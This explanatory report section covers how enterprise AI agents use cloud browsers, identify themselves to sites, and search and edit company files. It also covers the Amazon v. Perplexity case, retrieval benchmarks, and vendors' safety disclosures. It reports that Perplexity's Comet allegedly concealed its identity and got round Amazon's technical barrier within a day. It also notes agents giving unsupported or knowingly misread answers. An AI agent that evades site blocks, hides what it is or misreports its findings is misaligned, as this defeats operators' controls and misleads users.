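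Microsoft's tool uses the second arrangement. It became generally available on 19 October 2026 in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents. The Playwright Workspaces service creates isolated browser sessions in the cloud on demand, and a person can watch a session live and take control of it. Customers have to set up the service separately. If they want the agent to reach internal applications on a private Azure network, they have to add that connection during setup. Muralidharan recommends the tool for internal portals, vendor systems and older software that lacks a modern API.

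A fresh cloud browser has none of the employee's logins, so someone has to log in to Norfield's portal inside the remote session, or the company has to store a login for the agent. Microsoft's identity and access controls let a company limit which resources each agent can use, but they don't control what a portal account can do once the agent has logged in. A separate portal account that can file disputes but not change Norfield's bank details would be safer than an employee's login.

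Keeping the session separate from the employee's laptop also gives only limited protection. One of the uses Muralidharan lists is fetching data from vendor sites and entering it into private applications. An agent doing this connects the public web to the internal network, so a wrong total on Norfield's page can end up in the company's ledger.

An agent's provider may be able to access a user's password even when the agent can't. Muse, a personal agent that Meta released in the United States in September 2026, runs in a separate virtual machine for each user. Deutscher (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf*, reports that a second agent, Sentinel, reviews sensitive actions and keeps Muse from directly accessing card numbers and login details. Meta could still, in theory, access the data in these virtual machines, but it was testing a version that would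 prevent this and was due for release later in 2026.

An API avoids most of the difficulties described in this section. The company's software requests NF-2217 and receives the total as a number, without having to scroll or find buttons. Norfield can issue a key that reads invoices but cannot dispute them, and can withdraw it without locking out any employee. However, Norfield decides which functions the API offers. If it covers invoices but not disputes, the company can use it to read invoices but will still need a browser, or a person, for the correction.

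### How a site can recognise an agent

Website operators often want to know whether a visitor is a person or an agent, and agents often don't tell them. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 30 products in their Index don't disclose by default, to users or to third parties, that they are AI. This is limited evidence about browsing, because only five of the 30 are browser agents. They also worked from public documents and developers' replies, without testing how the products behave. They found no public information for 227 of the Index's 1,350 entries, and the gaps were most common in the safety entries and in the group that covers identification and conduct on the web, so an agent may have a way of identifying itself that isn't documented.

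An agent can identify itself in three main ways. The oldest is the user-agent string, a line of text in each request that names the software making it. ("User agent" is the web's old term for a browser and has nothing to do with AI.) Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves with a piece of text in their requests, according to Deutscher. The method is free, but any program can send any string, including that of an ordinary browser. Sites can also use the string to block agents that identify themselves honestly.

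Published address ranges are harder to fake. The agent's operator publishes a list of its servers' internet addresses, and the site checks whether a request came from one of them. This works for cloud browsers if the operator keeps the list current and doesn't use the addresses for unrelated traffic. A site can't identify an agent in an employee's own browser this way, because the agent's requests come from the same office or home connection as the employee's.

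The third way is to sign the requests. RFC 9421, an internet standard from 2024, specifies how software can attach a cryptographic signature to a web request. The operator keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key. For each request, the software uses the private key to sign selected parts of the message and adds two lines like these:

```
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority");created=1791000000;
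                 expires=1791000300;keyid="agent-key-7"
Signature: sig1=:[the signature, as a string of characters]:
```

The site looks up the public key and checks the signature. Here the signature covers `@authority`, the site's address, so a signature copied from a request to Norfield won't work at a bank. It also expires after 300 seconds. The signature doesn't depend on where the request came from, so it still works when the operator's IP addresses change.

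RFC 9421 is a general tool for signing, though, and doesn't specify how a site should find an agent operator's key or which operators to trust, so sites and operators need a further convention for that. Agents on users' own machines are again harder to handle, because anyone could try to extract a key that came with every copy of a browser. Even a valid signature shows only which operator's key signed the request, so Norfield would still not know whether the accounts department had authorised the agent to file a dispute.

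Sites can also look for signs that an agent gives unintentionally, such as unusual timing or mouse movements. These signs are unreliable, so a site that depends on them will sometimes block a person who types quickly or uses assistive software.

### Why robots.txt fits badly

Many sites publish instructions for automated visitors in a text file called robots.txt, a convention that dates from 1994. The file names crawlers, the programs that search engines and others use to collect pages in bulk, and lists the parts of the site each should avoid. Compliance is voluntary, and the formal standard, from 2022, states that the rules are not a form of access authorisation.

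A browser agent resembles a crawler because software chooses the next page, but it also resembles a person's browser because someone with an account asked for that page and is waiting for the result. An agent that must obey a rule keeping crawlers out of `/account/` can't do a job its user is entitled to do by hand. But if an agent can ignore the rule because a person sent it, a company could send one to 50,000 product pages and claim that this is also ordinary browsing.

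The file can also only list addresses that a named program should not fetch. It can't specify that an agent may read invoices but must leave disputes alone, or that it must ask the customer before paying. Sites still use it against agents because they have nothing better. In August 2025 Amazon added restrictions on Anthropic's Claude, Google's browser agent Project Mariner, OpenAI and Meta, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. Such restrictions affect only programs that identify themselves and comply, and Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is largely about an agent that did neither.

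### Amazon v. Perplexity

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Comet Assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that the complaint alleges Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and Perplexity released an update to get round it within 24 hours. The complaint also alleges that a Perplexity representative denied that Comet was "agentic", although the company marketed it as such.

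Amazon mainly argues that a business may decide which other businesses can buy from it on customers' behalf, and that those businesses should do so openly. It compares agents to food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. In its letter to Perplexity of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) added that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords and payment details, and that concealing the agent interfered with Amazon's security work. It also complained that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery.

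Perplexity replied that the agent belongs to the shopper, and that customers who may buy something themselves may also use software to do it, much as the Safari browser fills in an address at checkout. In Perplexity's view, Amazon objects because an agent doesn't look at advertisements and sponsored results. Amazon does have a commercial interest, and it was developing its own shopping tools, including "Buy For Me", which makes purchases on other companies' websites. But that interest doesn't answer the complaint about concealment, and the autofill comparison is weak because autofill doesn't choose the product.

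Amazon won the first ruling in March 2026, when federal district judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of password-protected parts of Amazon's systems while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to the order quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the injunction later that month and vacated it on 4 August.

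The appeal depended on who "accesses" a website when an agent operates it. Amazon had sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, which applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The appeals judges reasoned that the Assistant is a tool, not a person, and that to access a computer means to enter it. Comet runs on the customer's machine and loads Amazon's pages from there, while Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send back instructions. On those facts, the judges concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon. Amazon's claim under the equivalent California law failed for the same reason.

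Amazon had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an earlier case in which the Ninth Circuit held a social media aggregator liable. The judges distinguished that case because Perplexity's customers reached Amazon through their own computers. According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the judges were also concerned that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability.

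The Ninth Circuit only lifted the injunction and sent the case back to the district court, although Deutscher reported that it had dismissed the case. The judges wrote that they did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort. Their reasoning depends heavily on where the browser runs, and they did not rule on cloud browsers. A cloud browser loads Amazon's pages from the provider's servers, so a court could well decide that the provider is the one entering the site.

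It did say in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's article, points out that if the customer is the one accessing the site, the customer may also be the one breaking its rules. The same could be true of the accounts department if Norfield's terms forbid automated access, so someone should read them before the agent logs in.

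On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest bid on 10 September and left the ruling in place. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The accusation could matter a good deal because the judges had limited their ruling to the facts before them.

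Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Muse users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions they had agreed to as customers. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store login details, while Meta says the agent cannot see passwords. Both the block and the new complaint rely on contract law, which the August ruling left available to Amazon.

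## How an agent searches and changes company files

A file agent searches, reads and sometimes changes an organisation's documents. The invoice agent had an easy version of this job because its 40 PDFs were in one folder and took up little of the context window. Suppose the same company's legal department has 20,000 contracts and wants to know which ones renew automatically unless the company gives at least 90 days' notice.

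At 12 pages a contract and about 400 tokens a page, the collection comes to 96 million tokens. A context window of 1 million tokens holds 208 of these contracts, about 1%, so something has to choose what the model reads. In this invented collection, 600 contracts contain such a clause:

- 400 use the phrase "renew automatically"
- 150 use other wording, such as "shall continue for successive periods of twelve months"
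- 50 are scans, which are pictures of pages with no text for a computer to search

Another 950 scans don't contain the clause, but nobody can tell that without reading them.

### Searching an index

A company can prepare the collection before anyone asks a question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system picks out passages and a model answers from them. It usually works like this:

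1. A connector copies each contract, along with the list of people who may open it.
2. A parser extracts the text. Scans need optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of letters into text.
3. The software cuts the text into passages, called chunks. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, used chunks of 1,200 tokens with an overlap of 100. That would make five chunks per contract, or 100,000 in all.
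4. The software adds each chunk to an index. A keyword index records which words occur where. A vector index stores a list of numbers for each chunk, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar numbers.
5. When someone asks a question, the system ranks the chunks against it and gives the model the best few. Wang and colleagues used the top five.

Five chunks are enough to answer "What notice period does the Norfield contract require?" but not the legal department's question, because they can come from at most five of the 600 contracts.

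Chunks also lose their context. A chunk might contain "either party may prevent renewal by giving notice under clause 14", while clause 14 is four pages later and the supplier's name appears only on page 1. Overlapping the chunks by 100 tokens, a quarter of a page, can keep a sentence whole at a chunk boundary, but it's too short to include a clause four pages away.

The index is also a copy, so it can go out of date. Microsoft 365 Copilot searches an index that combines keywords and vectors. Microsoft updates it immediately when someone edits an indexed file, but adds new files on shared sites only once a day. Microsoft's list of supported file types includes Word, PowerPoint and PDF but not Excel, so a renewal schedule in a spreadsheet may not be in the index at all. Gemini Enterprise, Google's equivalent, can also copy files into an index. An incremental sync brings in new and changed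 items but, unlike a full sync, misses deletions and changes to people's access. In late 2025, Google ran incremental syncs every three hours by default, while customers could schedule full syncs of documents as rarely as once a week. A deleted draft contract could therefore keep appearing in answers for days.

### Searching the files themselves

The alternative is live search, in which the agent lists folders, runs queries and opens files as it goes. Wang and colleagues gave their file agent three tools, which list a folder, find files containing an exact phrase, and open a file. With those tools, the contract search might go as follows.

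1. The agent lists the main folder and finds a subfolder for each year.
2. It searches for "renew automatically". The tool returns at most 30 file names, so the agent has to repeat the search in smaller folders to find all 400.
3. It opens a match. The tool returns only the first 8,000 characters, about five pages, and the renewal clause is on page 9. The agent needs another tool that can read the text around a match.
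4. It tries other phrases, such as "successive periods", and finds 90 of the 150 contracts with different wording.
5. It stops searching and lists the contracts it has found.

This search finds 490 of the 600 contracts. Reading one page from each takes 196,000 tokens, which fits in the context window. The agent reads the current files rather than stale copies, but it can still open `Norfield_final.docx` when the signed version is `Norfield_final_2.docx`.

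A company can also have a model read every contract once, which is a workflow rather than an agent's search. Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues built such a system, LEXI, with a German law firm to review documents before company takeovers (*From Data Room to Report*, 2026). LEXI sorts documents by type, then answers a fixed list of questions about each one. It splits long documents into overlapping parts of several pages, and a further model call reconciles the answers.

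| | Top five chunks from an index | Live search | One pass over every contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads | 6,000 tokens | 196,000 tokens, plus search results | About 91 million tokens |
| Contracts found, out of 600 | At most 5 | 490 | Up to 550 |
| What it skips | Nearly everything | Unexpected wording and all scans | The 1,000 scans, which it can list as unreadable |

Wang and colleagues' file agent used an average of 343,000 tokens per question on a collection of 21,614 documents. At that rate, the 91 million tokens needed for the full pass would cover only about 265 questions. If the department saves the results in a table with a row for each contract, it can answer the next question about renewals without reading the contracts again.

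### Tests on small and large collections

Wang and colleagues tested both approaches in July 2026 with 500 questions about an invented company's emails, wiki pages, tickets and other records. They kept the questions and relevant documents the same while increasing the number of other documents. All the systems used Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. The scores, out of 100, combine correctness and completeness.

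| Documents | Keyword index | File agent | Vector index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7 | 77.4 | 58.1 |
| 21,614 | 64.9 | 62.6 | 44.2 |
| 131,876 | 55.2 | 50.9 | 36.0 |
| 511,959 | 50.5 | 30.7 | 29.9 |

The file agent's lead at the smallest size is within the margin of error. At 21,614 documents the two were still close, but the agent used 60 times as many tokens. The legal department's contracts are longer than these documents, so they fall between the second and third rows by volume of text.

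The results also depended on the type of question. With 42,587 documents, the file agent scored 56 on questions that needed a complete answer from several documents, while the keyword index scored 27, which favours live search for the renewal question. The index did better on questions that the collection couldn't answer, because the file agent sometimes kept searching until it settled on an unsupported answer.

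The best arrangement in the study combined the agent with a keyword index. Wang and colleagues had the agent search the index instead of the folders, and it scored 69.4 on 150 questions over the full collection, compared with 54.8 for the index alone and 36.9 for the agent with raw files. It also used about a ninth as many tokens as the raw-file agent. This suggests that the raw-file agent mostly had trouble finding the right files rather than reading them.

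I wouldn't assume these scores apply to a leading model. The keyword index also had an advantage because the questions often used the exact terms in the documents.

When Wang and colleagues tested reworded questions on 1,144 documents, the file agent led 73.3 to 63.9. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and Lumer, 2026) also found that exact text search generally beat vector search, although it used 116 questions about chat histories, and the scores depended strongly on the harness.

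Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested stronger models in September on 41 questions about invented financial documents. Each model answered the questions with only the relevant files and again with the whole collection, and Sánchez ran both tests three times. With the whole collection, Claude Fable 5's score fell from 89.4% to 77.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 85.2% to 67.5% and GPT-5.6-sol's from 82.9% to 78.9%. More than half of Fable 5's answers in the full collection came after its search budget had run out, so a larger budget might have helped. Sánchez found that some of the study's conclusions depended on how the grading software matched answers, so the drop is more informative than small differences between models.

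Neither study settles the legal department's renewal question, which needs a large share of the collection and asks for the latest matching document. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), the source of Wang and colleagues' documents and questions, leaves both kinds of question for future work.

### Why "no such clause found" is weak evidence

Suppose a lawyer asks an agent whether any contract lets a supplier raise its prices without limit when the contract renews. If the agent finds one, the lawyer can check the answer by opening the page and reading the clause, although a later amendment may have removed it.

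If the agent replies "no such clause found", the lawyer has no page to open to check the answer. The clause may not exist, or it may be in a scan the agent couldn't read, in a chunk that ranked too low for the agent to read, under wording the agent didn't try, or in a folder the lawyer has no permission to search.

How far a failed search should reassure the lawyer depends on how often the search finds things that are there. If *p* is the probability beforehand that the clause exists, and *r* is the chance that the search finds an existing clause, then the probability after a failed search is

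*p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*),

assuming the search never reports a clause that doesn't exist. On Wang and colleagues' full collection, the keyword index found at least one relevant document for 71.6% of the 150 questions, and the raw-file agent for 39.0%. With those rates and even odds at the start, a failed index search leaves a 22% chance that the clause exists, and a failed live search leaves 38%.

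A useful negative answer would therefore include the phrases the agent searched for, how many contracts it opened and how many returned no text. LEXI goes some way towards this. For each question about each document, the model must return either a passage with a page number or the label `not_found`, and the software then checks that the quoted passage occurs in the document. In a first test, a human expert checked 41 answers and found them all correct. As Hübers and colleagues note, this sample is too small for a reliable estimate. The result is still compatible with an error rate of about 7%, which would mean 1,400 wrong entries for 20,000 contracts.

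### Misread scans and superseded versions

OCR would let the agent search the 1,000 scans, but it introduces errors. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents in October on 70 questions about 1,435 scanned volumes of US Treasury accounts. The agents accessed the files through a simulated Dropbox whose search matched only file names. They sent pages to an OCR service and had to answer each question with one exact figure.

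Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, succeeded in 64.8% of its attempts and Gemini 4 Argon in 60.0%, but the difference was not significant. GPT-5.6 Terra came last with 16.7%. Misread digits were the most common cause of failure, at 36%. They affected 7% of answers on clear scans and 56% on very blurry ones.

In one task the correct figure was $6,679,298,407.45, but the 8 was faint and looked like a 6. In 16 of 30 attempts, the agent reported the figure with a 6 instead. It could have found the right digit by checking the figure against the totals on the page. In 30 failed replies across the whole test, the agent did such a check and got the right answer, but still reported the figure as printed.

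Asking an agent again is a poor safeguard, because agents often gave the same wrong number in all three attempts. Comparing the figure with a total or a second document is better. The test probably overstates the error rate for ordinary office scans, because Tambi and colleagues built the tasks around table cells whose values could be confirmed from the totals, and this choice favoured faint figures. They work for Veris AI, which makes the simulated Dropbox, and released the test with the OCR provider.

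Agents can misread tables even in clean files. A parser may turn a table of suppliers' notice periods into a run of numbers, with no clear link between each number and its supplier. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test from the data company Databricks, found that better-structured text raised agents' scores by an average of 16.1% in relative terms. Agents working directly from the documents averaged 34.1%, so a gain of that size would take them to about 40%. The models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are no longer the latest, and Databricks sells the parser that produced the improvement.

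An agent can read a contract correctly and still have the wrong version. If a 2024 amendment shortened Norfield's notice period from 90 days to 30, the original contract still contains a clear 90-day clause, and every search method in the table above would find it. LEXI can't yet detect versions or match amendments to contracts, but Hübers and colleagues plan to add both features. *LayerRAG-Bench* (2026) tests for this kind of error by pairing 80 current company policies with the versions they replaced. It gives no credit for an answer that accurately repeats an out-of-date document. For contracts, the company can help most by recording which amendment belongs to which contract before the agent starts.

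### Whose permissions the agent uses

Most office products let the agent act with the permissions of the employee who asks. Microsoft 365 Copilot returns only files that the employee could already open. Glean, which sells search and agents that work across a company's applications, copies each application's access rules and checks them each time an employee runs a query. Two lawyers who ask about renewals may therefore get different lists, and either list may omit some of the 20,000 contracts.

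An agent can instead have its own account, often called a service account. The legal department could give that account read access to only the contracts folder, and the file store's log would list the agent's actions separately from the employees'. But anyone who can use the agent may then see whatever its account can read. According to a reply in the forum thread *BigQuery table in Gemini Enterprise is fully accessible despite no access permissions*, data leaked in a test because Gemini fetched it with a service account, so the test user's own restrictions didn't apply. One forum reply is weak evidence about Google's product, but the same thing can happen with any agent that uses a shared account without checking who is asking.

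When an index stores copies of access lists, changes to those lists reach the agent late. If the index last copied the lists on Sunday and a lawyer leaves the Norfield team on Monday, the agent may still show that lawyer the team's files. Microsoft calls this a "stale permissions window". It recommends that AI products from other companies fetch files on demand, so that SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files and internal sites, can check access at the time of the request.

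Microsoft tested Copilot against ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Claude Enterprise on 18 May 2026, asking each to summarise SharePoint files under various restrictions. None of the four assistants could open a file that the user had no permission to see. When a data-protection policy blocked Copilot from processing a sensitive file, the other three still read it. Microsoft, which has a commercial interest in the comparison, presents this as a weakness of its rivals. But customers set up that policy to block Copilot, so, as expected, it didn't block the others. A company that uses several assistants should still test its restrictions on each of them.

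### Old sharing settings

An agent that acts with an employee's permissions can expose files that were shared too widely. Suppose that in 2019 someone in human resources saved a salary review on a SharePoint site and gave access to "Everyone except external users", a built-in group that includes all employees. For years the review stayed private only because nobody else knew the site existed. Then an employee asks Copilot what account managers earn, and it quotes the review. The access controls worked as designed, since the employee already had permission to open the file.

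Microsoft warned customers in 2024 that Copilot uses broadly shared files even if the user is unaware of them. Microsoft says common causes of broad sharing include default settings that share files with everyone and file permissions that no longer match the site's.

Links are a partial exception. Sharing a file through a company-wide link makes it searchable in Copilot only for people who have opened the link. Glean's *Permissions* describes a similar rule for Google Drive, though a file can also appear if its owner has made it searchable or, optionally, if someone has posted the link in a Slack channel that the employee belongs to.

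To help administrators find such files, Microsoft offers a report on how many people can reach each site and a review in which site owners confirm or remove access. In the meantime, administrators can reduce the exposure with two settings. Restricted Access Control limits a site to named groups, while Restricted Content Discovery keeps the site out of Copilot and company-wide search without changing anyone's access. The second setting is weaker because anyone with the salary review's address can still open it. In Microsoft's May test, Copilot could also still find a file on a hidden site if the user had recently worked with that file.

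### Changing files and undoing the changes

An agent with read-only access cannot damage files, but it can still reveal their contents, for example by following instructions hidden in a document. Write access adds the risk of losing or corrupting the originals.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can read, change and permanently delete files in the folders that a user connects. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, Cowork asks for consent before permanently deleting anything. This requirement doesn't cover computer use, in which Claude clicks and types on the user's screen and can reach files outside the connected folders. It also applies only to deletion, though overwriting a signed contract with a faulty draft can do as much harm as deleting it. Anthropic advises users to give Claude a dedicated working folder and keep backups.

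For organisations, Anthropic requires approval in each task before Cowork uses a connector's write tools, unless an administrator changes the setting. Tools that the connector labels as read-only are exempt. Most custom connectors lack these labels, so employees must also approve searches that use them.

Suppose the legal department lets an agent enter the renewal date in each of the 490 contract files it found, and the agent swaps the day and month in 40 of them. Many cloud file stores keep earlier versions, so someone can restore the old text, but they first have to work out which 40 files are wrong. Restoring a whole file also removes any edits colleagues have made since the agent's change. A folder on a laptop may have no earlier versions. For larger losses, a company needs a separate backup. Mustafi and Bhasin's *What's New in Security & Compliance for SharePoint* presents Microsoft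 365 Backup as a way to recover content that people or Copilot have produced.

An activity log helps a company find the 40 files. Cowork can send the company's security team a record of tool calls, file access and approvals, although Anthropic warns that this doesn't replace audit logging for compliance. When Cowork runs on an employee's own computer, the conversation history stays there, and administrators on the Enterprise plan can retrieve only the most recent 30 days. If a department discovers the swapped dates only at the first missed deadline, the relevant history may be too old for administrators to retrieve. Even if the log records that the agent changed a file, the company can restore the file only if the old text is stored somewhere.

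It would be safer for the agent to leave the contracts unchanged and write a new spreadsheet listing each contract, the proposed date and the page it came from. A lawyer can check a sample against the pages, and a simple script can then copy the approved dates into the contract files while saving the old values. The department should keep that spreadsheet out of the folders the agent searches, or next year the agent may find its own list and cite it as evidence.

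## What vendors document about their agents

In February 2026, Staufer and colleagues published the AI Agent Index, an audit of what vendors publicly document about safeguards such as approval gates, activity logs and read-only access. It covers 30 products with 45 fields each, or 1,350 entries, as of 31 December 2025. Its counts describe what vendors disclose and are only indirect evidence of what the products do.

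### How the audit worked

Seven of the paper's authors filled in the entries from product documentation, websites, demonstrations, published papers and governance documents. Each author covered certain fields across products, which helped keep the standard consistent across vendors. A second annotator reviewed every entry, and the team discussed the 37 on which annotators disagreed. Some annotators opened accounts to look at the interfaces, but they ran no experiments.

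Staufer and colleagues emailed vendors on 12 December 2025 and gave them until 11 January to correct their entries, a period that included the year-end holidays. About 23% replied in some form, and only 4 of 30 gave substantive comments, so for most products the vendor has neither confirmed nor disputed the entry. The 2024 edition had a better response, which Staufer and colleagues attribute to the academic projects it included.

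The annotators wrote "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they could confirm that something was absent. Totals that combine the two entries can easily hide this difference.

The paper groups Comet, Perplexity's browser, with agents that give users "no means for user involvement during execution". But the product's entry, AI Agent Index's *Comet*, records that users can pause or stop the agent at any time and can see a trace of everything it does. The annotator hadn't seen Comet ask for approval, so couldn't decide between L4 (the user approves) and L5 (the user only observes). Yet ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*, an article from India's institute of chartered accountants, describes an update from before the Index's cutoff that lets users require explicit permission before Comet logs in or buys anything.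 The article is a secondhand account of Perplexity's announcement and doesn't show that the permission setting works, but it suggests that L4 was the better rating.

### Three product families

Staufer and colleagues sort the products by how people mainly use them.

| Family | Products | Examples | Typical autonomy | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code, Manus | L1–L3 | 44% |
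| Browser agents | 5 | Comet, ChatGPT Atlas, Opera Neon | L4–L5 | 60% |
| Enterprise workflow platforms | 13 | Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Agentforce, HubSpot Breeze | L1–L2 in design, L3–L5 in use | 66% |

A typical chat application carries out one set of actions and then waits for the user's next message, while a browser agent usually works through a whole task after one request. On an enterprise platform, employees build agents for other employees or for customers, usually by arranging triggers and actions on a visual canvas. Eight of the 13 platforms have agents that use customer relationship management (CRM) systems, the databases where companies keep their contacts and sales.

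The boundaries between families are loose. Staufer and colleagues put Claude Code in the chat family but rate it L1 to L4, because in plan mode it behaves much like a chatbot, while with automatic approval on it can take many steps without asking. The AI Agent Index website lists Browser Use as an enterprise platform, while the paper discusses it as a browser agent. A buyer learns more from a product's own entry, and from checking which mode employees will use, than from the typical range for its family.

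### Agents that run when nobody is watching

The rating for enterprise platforms is split between building an agent and running it. The person building the agent chooses its triggers, actions and restrictions, and the software at most offers suggestions. Once the agent is live, an event such as a new email or a changed database record can start it, and it may finish without anyone checking on it.

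HubSpot, which sells CRM software, describes an example in *Create and customize agents in the agent builder*, where an employee builds an agent that reviews a closed deal and prepares a summary for the team that will look after the new customer. The employee tests the agent, corrects its instructions and adds it to a workflow that starts whenever a deal closes. Even if the employee read all the test output, an error that appears only in unusual deals would first turn up in a live run.

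Staufer and colleagues name six platforms whose deployed agents often run at L3–L5 with no human involvement during the task: Glean, Google Gemini Enterprise, IBM watsonx, Microsoft Copilot Studio, n8n and OpenAI AgentKit. The list is probably incomplete, since it omits HubSpot Breeze, which their case study rates L5 when an event triggers it. The ratings cover each platform's most capable agent, so they describe what the platforms allow. A company using the same software can require approval before every change, and the Index has no data on how many do.

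### Approval, stopping and records

The counts below are out of 30 products.

| Control | What the vendors' documents describe |
|---|---|
| Approval gates | 3 command-line or developer agents ask before sensitive operations such as editing files; 4 browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logins and payments |
| Live oversight | 5 have a "watch mode" for critical actions |
| Stopping | 20 have a way to pause or stop; 4 run autonomously with no documented stop option |
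| Activity traces | 10 show detailed actions and reasoning; 6 show summarised reasoning without detailed tool calls |
| Sandboxes | 9 run in a sandbox or virtual machine |
| Third-party testing | 3 document it; 23 have no information about it |

The first row describes two common patterns and doesn't list every approval gate. HubSpot, for instance, requires approval by default and fits neither pattern.

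Stop controls also vary in precision. On some enterprise platforms, a company can only stop all agents or withdraw the deployment. If an agent is entering wrong dates for one supplier, the company might have to halt the agent's work for every other supplier too. The four products with no documented stop option are Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n.

In the invoice example, a summary such as "compared the October invoices with the portal" would look the same whether the search for NF-2201 had found the invoice or had misread the date and returned nothing. With the tool calls and results, an employee in the accounts department could see which had happened. For many enterprise agents, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs at all.

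Sandboxes are mostly a feature of developer tools and browser agents. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, lets the agent write only to the folder where the user started it and its subfolders. Documentation for seven of the 13 enterprise platforms describes guardrails that customers can set up but no sandbox. A sandbox offers little protection to the records an agent is supposed to change, so this omission is less worrying than it may seem. For a CRM agent, narrow permissions and a way to restore old values would probably help more.

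### The 135 empty safety fields

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* lists them as guardrails, sandboxing, the risks evaluated, safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, bug bounties (rewards for people who report security flaws) and known incidents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (eight fields for each of 30 products), or 56%.

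This total combines different kinds of information. A vendor can fill the benchmark field by publishing a capability score for its agent, while an empty incident field may mean that nothing has gone wrong or that nobody has reported it. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields, and its incident entry is a cyber-espionage campaign. A full row is therefore evidence of openness but a poor guide to the product's safety.

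The gap between browser agents and enterprise platforms is also too small to rely on. The paper reports that 66% of information is missing for enterprise platforms and 60% for browser agents, while the university's announcement puts the figures at 63% and 64%. Both report much less missing information for chat applications.

For 25 of the 30 products, vendors disclose no results from internal safety tests. According to AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, only 4 of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy have a published safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high. The paper's case study of ChatGPT Agent lists only that product and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated system card (a developer's report on a system's tests and risks), and the Claude Code entry relies on the card for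 the Opus 4.5 model.

People can reasonably disagree about whether testing the model is enough. Nearly all the products outside China run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a weakness found in one of those models is relevant to many products. But the model's developer can't test every set of tools and permissions that other companies will add. A model that rarely follows bad instructions does limited harm in an agent that drafts summaries, but much more in one that can send payments. Staufer and colleagues therefore want agents evaluated with their actual tools, and the case for doing so is strong.

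Enterprise vendors publish compliance certificates, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, more often than evaluations of their agents. The certificates cover how a company manages security and protects data. They are useful, but they don't measure how accurately an agent does its work, such as whether it enters the right totals on invoices.

### HubSpot Breeze and the split of responsibility

HubSpot Breeze is a good example of how many parties shape one enterprise agent. When Staufer and colleagues examined it, Breeze ran only on OpenAI's models and chose among them automatically. HubSpot supplies the platform and the basic prompt templates. The customer does most of the rest:

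- writes the instructions
- chooses the actions and the data the agent can use
- turns on write access, since custom agents can only read by default
- decides who may run or edit the agent
- chooses the event that starts it

If a sales manager builds an agent that fills in the renewal date when a deal closes, and it enters the wrong year in 50 records, the cause may be the manager's ambiguous instructions, HubSpot's template handling dates badly, or an arithmetic mistake by the model. The customer can read the reasoning steps for each run but can't inspect the model, and HubSpot can't know in advance what every customer means by "renewal date". Staufer and colleagues conclude that neither side fully controls or sees the other's contribution, and that customers end up responsible for agent-specific safeguards. Their conclusion is about practical control, while the contract determines who pays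 for the errors.

Customers are also responsible for permissions, which are easy to overlook. HubSpot's *Run agents and review output* explains that an agent started by an automation uses its owner's permissions. This carries the same risk as a shared service account. If the owner is a sales manager, a junior employee's edit could trigger a run that uses records only the manager may open. Choosing an owner with narrow access would reduce this risk, but the agent may then fail at actions the owner can't perform.

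Some of the Index's findings on Breeze are out of date. Staufer and colleagues thought Breeze's focus on internal databases created "a natural sandbox" that limited its effect on the outside world. By October 2026, customers could let a Breeze agent browse the web and connect it to external systems through MCP, so that limit now holds only if the customer leaves those actions out.

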